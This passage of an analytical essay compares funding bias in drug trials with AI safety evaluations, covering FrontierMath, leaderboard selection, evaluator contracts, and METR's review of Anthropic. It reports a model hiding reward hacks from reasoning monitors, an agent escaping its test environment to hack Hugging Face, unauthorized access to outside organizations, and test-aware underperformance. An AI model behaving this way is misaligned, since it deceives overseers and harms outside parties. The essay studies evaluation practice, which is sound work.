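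*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) is the closest thing to a systematic comparison of what developers and outsiders report. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and had declined in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers could report on things like the source of the training data. These differences resemble research agenda bias more than a funding effect, because the study doesn't show whether developers and outsiders reach different answers to the same question.

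A better design, modeled on the rival drug trials, could have several developers run the same tests on their own and their rivals' models. A reviewer could then check whether each company's models did better when that company ran the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's models, according to Brundage and colleagues, but a single exchange between two companies is too little to show a pattern.

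### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's role concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and accepted that it should have pushed harder for openness. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

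OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was holding back. OpenAI had agreed verbally with Epoch AI not to train its models on them, but outsiders could not verify that it kept to the agreement. A model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, which solved about 10%. The gap is too large to be chance, but the two tests differed in several ways:

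- **The model.** OpenAI had adjusted the released version for everyday use, with more weight on speed and cost.
- **Computing power.** OpenAI had said that its figure came from aggressive settings, which let the model work on each problem for longer.
- **The software around the model.** OpenAI may have used a more powerful setup for running the model and its tools.
- **The problems.** Epoch AI used 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180.

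These differences could explain the whole gap without any cheating. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released version would probably have done well on those problems too. The 25% score may have been an accurate measurement of a system that customers couldn't buy, much as a drug trial can accurately measure the effect of a dose that few patients take.

OpenAI has since endorsed the kind of disclosure that would have made the two scores easier to compare. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it says evaluators increasingly need to state which system they tested, with what tools and resources, how they drew out its abilities, and how they validated the results.

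### Picking the best of many attempts

A developer can also gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It reported that a few large companies could test many versions privately and choose which to make public. Meta had tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

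Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good, and that each one's measured score equals its true level plus random noise from the limited number of votes. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 97.5% of scores will fall less than 1.96 standard deviations above the true level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. So the best score is about as likely as not to be at least 1.96 standard deviations too high. Its average excess is slightly larger:

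| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |

If the noise in ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points, a developer that tests 27 equally good versions and reports only the best score will appear to gain about 20 points over one that tests a single version of the same quality. This is the same problem as measuring many outcomes in a drug trial and reporting only the best.

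LMArena, which runs the site, replied that every developer was free to submit more models, so a company that tested fewer was not treated unfairly. It also argued that new votes after release remove the part of a score that is due to luck. New votes do shrink that part. In the example, if the private tests supplied a quarter of a model's eventual votes, the 20-point excess would fall to about 5. But launch publicity uses the first score, and smaller developers may not be able to afford 27 versions.

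Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be genuine. Choosing the best version is reasonable product development, like dropping weak drugs after phase II. The remedy is to test the chosen version again and publish only the new result. That result must also be for the product that people can use. Meta promoted Llama 4 with the Arena score of an experimental version that differed from the model it released.

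Singh and colleagues also had an interest, since several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard. That is a reason to check their estimates, but picking the best of 27 scores tends to inflate the result regardless of who does the analysis.

### What evaluators agree to in exchange for access

Access matters most for models that are not yet public. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks with a model and often had only days. Most could only send it questions and read its answers. Developers sometimes changed the model during testing, and often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions.

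The most detailed published terms for outside testing come from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from its contracts. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI lists a report on GPT-5 by the evaluation organization METR among those published after this review.

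OpenAI describes this review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But one excerpt from the contract requires written approval before any publication and does not limit the reasons for refusing it. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. Another excerpt, however, lets researchers publish noncommercial findings without approval if they come from a publicly available version of the model. An assessor with an unwelcome result could then repeat the test after release and publish the findings, but too late to influence the decision to release the model.

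The approval clause resembles the publication agreements that Kasenda and colleagues found in drug trial protocols. Both show what a company could do, but not how often it did so. OpenAI has published criticism of its own methods. When outside assessors reviewed its risk testing for the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organizations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organization but work inside the developer. The letter's conditions are stricter than OpenAI's earlier terms in several respects:

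| | OpenAI's terms, 2025 | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Offered to all assessors, and never dependent on results | Never dependent on findings, and no other significant business with the developer |
| Publication | Needs OpenAI's approval for work on unreleased models | Evaluator has editorial control; developer may redact only for listed reasons and within a time limit |
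| Secrecy | Contract terms are confidential | Evaluator discloses its access and the terms of the evaluation |
| Access | Public or nearly finished models by default, with more if the test requires it | Same as the developer's own highly privileged staff |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the pledge, though he allowed that they may be a first step toward it.

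Better contracts don't remove evaluators' incentive to stay on good terms with the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. A developer can create this pressure without threatening anyone, since it can invite a different evaluator next time and nobody outside would know why. The pressure is also hard to measure, because a softened report looks the same as a report on a model with few problems.

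### Money from developers' employees

Evaluators can have financial ties to AI developers other than payment for a particular evaluation. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, gives unusually precise figures in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025 it received no money from AI developers as organizations and carried out no paid evaluations, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

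A review that recorded only who paid for each evaluation would class Transluce's work as independent, but one that counted donors' ties to developers might not. Employees who own shares in a developer can lose money if an evaluation damages it. Some of these donors may also have given because they worry about AI and want strict testing. The figures don't show donors' motives, but readers can at least take the figures into account, which they can't do with evaluators that publish no such breakdown.

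Joe Bak-Coleman, first author of the study of industry ties in social media research, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to the industry through donors, foundations and staff who move between the two. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that the standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations.

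Drug research gives reason to take these gaps seriously, since authors' financial ties predicted trial outcomes even after adjustment for funding. Bak-Coleman documents ties and loopholes but does not show that they made any evaluation come out wrong. People who can test advanced AI models have often worked at the companies that build them, so a strict ban on former employees would also exclude much of the available expertise.

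### Trials of AI tutors

Some AI products can be tested in ordinary randomized trials, which makes them easier to compare with drugs. Two trials of AI mathematics tutors in 2026 had very different sponsors, but both measured the benefit in standard deviations of students' test scores.

| | Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) | Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away* |
|---|---|---|
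| Tutor | Google's Gemini | Khan Academy's Khanmigo |
| Funding | Google.org and the Gates Foundation | A private foundation, two Canadian research councils and the research network J-PAL |
| Developer's role | Led the research and helped write the report | Gave guidance and supplied usage data |
| Setting | 12 schools in Sierra Leone | 18 schools in Tennessee |
| Comparison | Usual mathematics lessons | Usual remedial sessions, some with other software |
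| Duration | Nine weeks | Two school years |
| Benefit | 0.26 (interval 0.03 to 0.49) | 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year |

The developer's trial found a benefit three to four times as large, and it also had good safeguards. According to *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2025), Google and its partner, the education group Fab AI, registered the trial on September 18, 2025, before lessons began on October 6. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

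The choice of comparison may have mattered more than any of this. Classes with Gemini also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a set lesson structure, while the other classes continued as usual. Any of these changes could have helped even without AI. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that the benefit came from the whole package, including the teachers' work. To isolate the tutor's effect, a trial would have to give the other classes the same devices and lesson structure with ordinary practice software.

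The paper also makes the result sound more certain than it is. It equates the benefit with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, based on how much students in low- and middle-income countries typically learn in a year. On the same scale, the lower end of the confidence interval is about two months.

Oreopoulos and Low were more skeptical of the AI tutor and concluded that the benefit probably came mostly from structured practice. Students who practiced on Khan Academy without AI had made similar gains in other research, and the median student in this trial messaged the tutor in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake.

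Khan Academy did not pay for this trial, but it could still choose which result to publicize. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Khan, stresses that the organization had no part in designing or running the study. He then picks out 0.14 as "the number I want to anchor on". That figure is a legitimate estimate of the effect of a full year of active participation, but it is about twice the average effect on all students assigned to the program.

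The two trials can't show whether funding caused the gap between their results, because they also differ in country, tutor, teachers, length and comparison, and there is only one trial of each kind. The gap could also be due to chance, because the interval for the Gemini trial includes 0.06 and 0.08. The Gemini result isn't unusual, either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average benefit of 0.19 across 14 other studies, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.29.

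That interval also gives a rough idea of how many trials a proper comparison would need. Its width implies that results vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If developer funding inflated the measured benefit by 0.1, half the average effect, researchers would need about 60 developer-funded and 60 independent trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to show that the two groups of trials had tested similar tutors against similar alternatives.

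## Where the drug evidence applies to AI safety evaluations and where it fails

Until someone compares AI evaluations by funding or access terms, nobody can say how much developers bias them. The Cochrane ratio of 1.27 can't fill the gap, because it reflects how companies test drugs and how regulators check them. The drug evidence is more useful as a list of the steps at which a company can influence a study. Each step has a counterpart in AI evaluation:

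| Step | Example from industry-funded research | Counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The sugar industry paid for work on a tooth decay vaccine, not on eating less sugar | The developer chooses which risks to test |
| Comparator | A rival's drug at a poor dose | A rival's model at unfavorable settings, or a danger threshold that the developer sets |
| Outcome | Cholesterol instead of heart attacks | A benchmark score instead of harm in ordinary use |
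| Selective reporting | Failed antidepressant trials left unpublished | The best of many scores, with the others left out |
| Wording | "Well tolerated" despite excess deaths | A public summary that sounds more certain than the internal report |
| Control of data | The sponsor's right to approve a manuscript | The developer's right to redact an evaluator's evidence |

### Choosing the question, the comparison and the outcome

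AI developers largely decide what anyone examines before a model's release, although outsiders test public models without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate", so the firms also decide when an outside assessment is needed.

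These sources describe a power developers have, but not how they have used it. The best data still come from Reuel and colleagues, who found that outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly than developers did.

Important questions can also go unasked without any company influence. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This ability matters because overseers read the reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Nobody knew about it when the model came out because the test that measures it did not yet exist.

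Comparisons between models depend on settings, much as drug trials depend on doses. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Google's new Gemini 4 Argon the same overall score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 60% of the cost per task. But that cost reflected a temporary half-price discount. At full price, the same tasks would have cost about 22% more than with GPT-6 Astra, judging from the figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Artificial Analysis reported both prices, but a developer that runs its own comparison can choose to report only the price that favors its model.

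Safety tests often have no rival model for comparison, so the developer tests whether its model stays below a dangerous level of ability. The developer usually sets that level itself, like a sponsor picking the margin in a non-inferiority trial. As in those trials, the result should count as below the threshold only if the whole range of plausible values is below it. If the threshold is 50% on a set of hacking tasks and the model scores 45%, with an interval from 36% to 54%, the test has not shown that the model is safe.

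Developers also have no agreed primary outcome. One much-discussed danger is that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic has discussed whether AI makes its research twice as fast. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) instead finds no significant "end-to-end acceleration", which readers can't easily compare with Anthropic's measure.

Even one measure can give very different results depending on how it is analyzed. In 2026, METR, the evaluation organization, estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main analysis used a score that combines many benchmarks and found 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Alternative analyses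 of the score gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR published the whole range, but an analyst who chose among these defensible calculations after seeing the results might report almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

### Anthropic's public and private reports

The METR assessment also provides some of the best evidence on wording. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more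 informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt. By the standard of a non-inferiority trial, Anthropic had not ruled out a factor of two. The example is a single sentence, and Brinsa is a commentator summarizing METR's account. Still, researchers found much of the evidence against drug companies through the same kind of comparison between public and internal documents, which outsiders can seldom make with an AI developer.

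The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's publications. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The assessment reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

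METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

These terms are better than those of many drug trials. Most of the trials that Kasenda and colleagues checked did not report the sponsor's rights over publication, whereas METR's readers know what rights Anthropic had and that it used them. But they still can't check the conclusion. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a faster way to build AI would be valuable to competitors. However, a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and outside readers couldn't tell the difference.

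A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions can also train its next model on them, which was the worry about FrontierMath. Drug trials don't carry this risk, because a company can't make a pill more effective by reading the trial protocol. Current methods of outside testing do little to keep evaluators' private material from the model's owner, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in AI evaluation.

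### Differences between drug trials and AI evaluations

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis. A reviewer who recorded only funding would class the assessment as independent, even though Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and METR will need the company's agreement to do such work again. That reviewer would also miss other ties. Bak-Coleman notes, citing METR's own disclosures, that one METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment. The forum's standard requires evaluators to state only whether their staff work for the developer at the same time, so METR could correctly answer no, and it disclosed more than the standard required.

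Dependence on access did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion under these terms, though it doesn't show whether METR would have been blunter without them.

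A favorable result is much harder to define for AI than for drugs. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defense. Skill at finding weaknesses in software also helps attackers, and Google's safety report assesses cybersecurity as a misuse risk. A high cybersecurity score can therefore attract customers and alarm regulators. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is also ambiguous. Bak-Coleman describes it as a pre-IPO assessment, and investors may like rapid progress, but people worried about AI may see it as a reason to slow the company down.

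A review that ignored which result helps the developer could miss a large bias. Suppose developers overstate a model's abilities by 10 points in product announcements and understate them by 10 points in safety reports. If a reviewer combines equal numbers of each, the average error is zero. Similarly, the results of rival companies' statin trials partly canceled out until Bero and colleagues separated the trials by sponsor. Reviewers of AI evaluations would have to separate them by purpose, or record in advance which result would help the developer in each document.

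A drug keeps the same ingredients after its trial, but developers often adjust a model after testing it. The test result may then describe a system that nobody uses, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's FrontierMath score. Developers can also change the instructions, tools and filters around a model without retraining it.

A model that picks up signs of a test may also act more carefully than it would with real users, or perform below its ability. Google's safety report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Drug researchers avoid a related problem by blinding patients, but evaluators have no placebo to give a model, so they have to make tests look like ordinary use. If they fail, the developer's test and the independent test will be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either is right.

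AI evaluations are much easier to repeat than drug trials. Repeating a trial takes new patients and often years, but anyone who can pay for access to a released model can rerun many tests within days. Outsiders can also run tests that didn't exist when the model came out, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer that exaggerates a public model's score therefore risks a quick correction.

But outsiders can rerun evaluations only on models they can use. Much of the METR assessment concerned unreleased models that Anthropic's staff already used, and METR examined records and interviews without trying the models itself. Those models matter for claims about AI speeding up AI research because staff can use them to help build their successors before the public has access. So outsiders are least able to check some of the most important safety claims.

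### Unwelcome findings that developers publish

Developers do publish findings that make them look bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Reward hacking is when a model takes a shortcut to a high grade without doing the task properly.

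According to Google's safety report, which Cheng quotes, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track real hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 by the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation.

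OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more serious events. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The European Commission could open formal investigations as early as December 2026 and could impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

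These cases show that developers do not publish only good news. How much more they show about openness depends on whether the company would have gained or lost by staying silent. Google's finding came from a small run that was not part of any product, and it supported the company's policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic had less choice, because the organizations their agents had hacked might have discovered and announced the intrusions. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is more persuasive evidence of openness, because it concerned the company's own safety threshold and relied on data that only Anthropic could provide.

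Disclosures alone also can't show what a company withheld. If one developer makes 10 unwelcome findings and another makes 80, and each publishes 8, they will look equally open, although the first has published 80% of its findings and the second 10%.

A doctor who saw the three negative antidepressant trials published in journals could have taken them as a sign that companies report their failures, but the FDA's files contained 24 negative trials. No similar list exists for AI evaluations, so a reader can count the unfavorable results that developers disclosed but can't work out what share of the total they make up.

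The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests cover "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The companies may have left out something damaging, or the officials may have needed more detail.

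### Which drug remedies could transfer

A public register would deal most directly with the missing denominator, the total number of tests run. Before running a test, the evaluator would record the exact model version, the settings, the main outcome, the danger threshold and the terms of access. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators state which risk they are testing and in what context of use. A register should record the risk and context too, because a test that represents a typical user can't show what a skilled attacker could do.

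Developers run too many tests to register them all. A register could cover only the tests a developer plans to use in deciding whether to release a model, as with the FDA's rule for drug trials. Evaluators might need to keep some details secret, because published questions could end up in training data or help an attacker. A registrar could store those details in a sealed, dated file and open it later.

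Registration would not fix weak thresholds or unimportant questions. It also might not work as well as the heart trials suggest, because Kaplan and Irvin could not separate its effect from other changes around 2000. Someone would also have to compare the reports with the register, since drug researchers often switched outcomes even after registering them.

Conflict-of-interest rules should be easy to transfer, because medicine already has detailed ones. The AI Evaluator Forum issued its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators wrote the rules for themselves. Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with older rules and finds it looser:

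| Type of tie | Rule in science or medicine | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Past work for the company | The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months | Asks about simultaneous work |
| Ties to a competitor | US heart associations count them as relevant, and a guideline panelist who has them can't vote on affected recommendations | Requires disclosure of a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly bar a competitor's control |

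An evaluator with ties to a developer's competitor could be too harsh, just as one with ties to the developer could be too lenient. In trials of diabetes drugs, results were less favorable when a competitor was the sponsor. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new embedded assessors, received an investment in 2025 from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Public documents don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire.

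A regulator's files would be more useful than a voluntary standard, because Turner and colleagues needed such files to measure selective publication. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories should also send the AI Office a report on the risks of their most powerful models. Outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, which the code defines only in broad terms. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be.

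These files could eventually allow a comparison like Turner and colleagues', but they have gaps. Drug companies must give the FDA their planned analyses and raw data to win approval, but AI developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the hacking incidents, partly because of its research exemption. If the exemption covers internal testing, the files will be least complete for the models that outsiders can't test.

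*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals before the U.S. Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's system, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see tests that never reach an application. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. For research on bias, it matters most whether the regulator would receive every relevant test and later let outsiders see the records.

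Independent reanalysis could be easier for AI evaluations than in medicine. The team that reanalyzed Study 329 had to read paper forms, but a model's answers are already digital, so a second team could quickly rescore them if the developer or evaluator shared them. For unreleased models, the obstacle is confidentiality. Developers could agree to release redacted evidence after a fixed period, once it no longer helps competitors. Later researchers could use METR's list of what it couldn't discuss to decide what to ask for.

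Some proposals would change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could help start. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Either could weaken an evaluator's financial reason to please any one developer. But all developers share an interest in avoiding findings that would bring strict regulation, and cigarette companies also paid for research through a joint body. A fund would need managers whom the industry can't replace. It would also need guaranteed access to models, because evaluators depend on access more than on money.

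The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that outside evaluation, if badly designed, might still overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Drug research supports the warning, because standard quality checks did not explain the funding effect in drug studies.

### An experiment on access terms

Researchers could measure the effect of access terms by giving evaluators the same model under different terms. With AI, unlike drugs, they can also plant flaws in the model, so they know in advance what evaluators should find. That would avoid the problem in the mobile phone studies, where results differed by funder but nobody knew which group was right.

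The experiment could work like this:

1. A neutral funder recruits 48 small teams and gives each the same payment, time and computing budget.
2. Engineers plant ten flaws in a model, such as a tendency to give dangerous instructions to users who claim to be doctors. They then freeze the model so that every team tests the same version.
3. The funder registers a set of tests and a main outcome, and leaves the teams some time to explore on their own. The developer records in a sealed file which result it would prefer on each test.
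4. A random draw assigns each team to one of four sets of terms. The developer either can or can't review and redact the team's report, and either decides whether the team gets access to the next model or has no say in it.
5. Each team sends its raw results to the funder before the developer sees anything, and then writes its report.
6. Readers who don't know the terms count the flaws in each report and rate how favorable its conclusion is.

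Comparing the raw results with the final reports would show where any influence occurs. If teams that depend on the developer find as many flaws as other teams but report fewer, the terms affect reporting. If they find fewer flaws, they may have searched less hard or chosen easier questions. The developer's sealed preferences would determine which results count as favorable.

The number of teams needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose teams report 80% of the planted flaws when the developer can't review their work and 60% when it can. If every flaw were an independent test, researchers would need about 80 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But results from the same team aren't independent, because some teams are better at finding flaws than others. With a correlation of 0.2 between flaws in the same team's report, ten flaws provide as much information as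 about 3.6 independent ones, so each group needs about 23 teams. With four groups of 12, researchers can compare the 24 teams whose work the developer can review with the 24 whose work it can't, then regroup the same teams to study future access.

That is many more teams than the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members could supply, so the funder would have to recruit university groups as well. The measured effect would be smaller than the real one if the teams cared little about losing future access, if they were unusually frank because they knew they were in an experiment, or if the developer that agreed to take part was one that interferes little. A finding of no difference would therefore be less informative than a finding of a large one.

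Existing evaluations could provide a cheaper first test. Outsiders could rerun published pre-release tests on the released models and check whether scores change more where the developer had more control over the original report. Changes to the models between the two tests would add noise, and they could skew the comparison if developers with strict terms also change their models more. In its open letter, the forum asks developers to embed several organizations and let them publish how their conclusions differ, which would allow a second comparison. If those organizations work under different terms, comparing their conclusions about the same model would be the closest AI equivalent to comparing rival drug companies' trials of the same two drugs.
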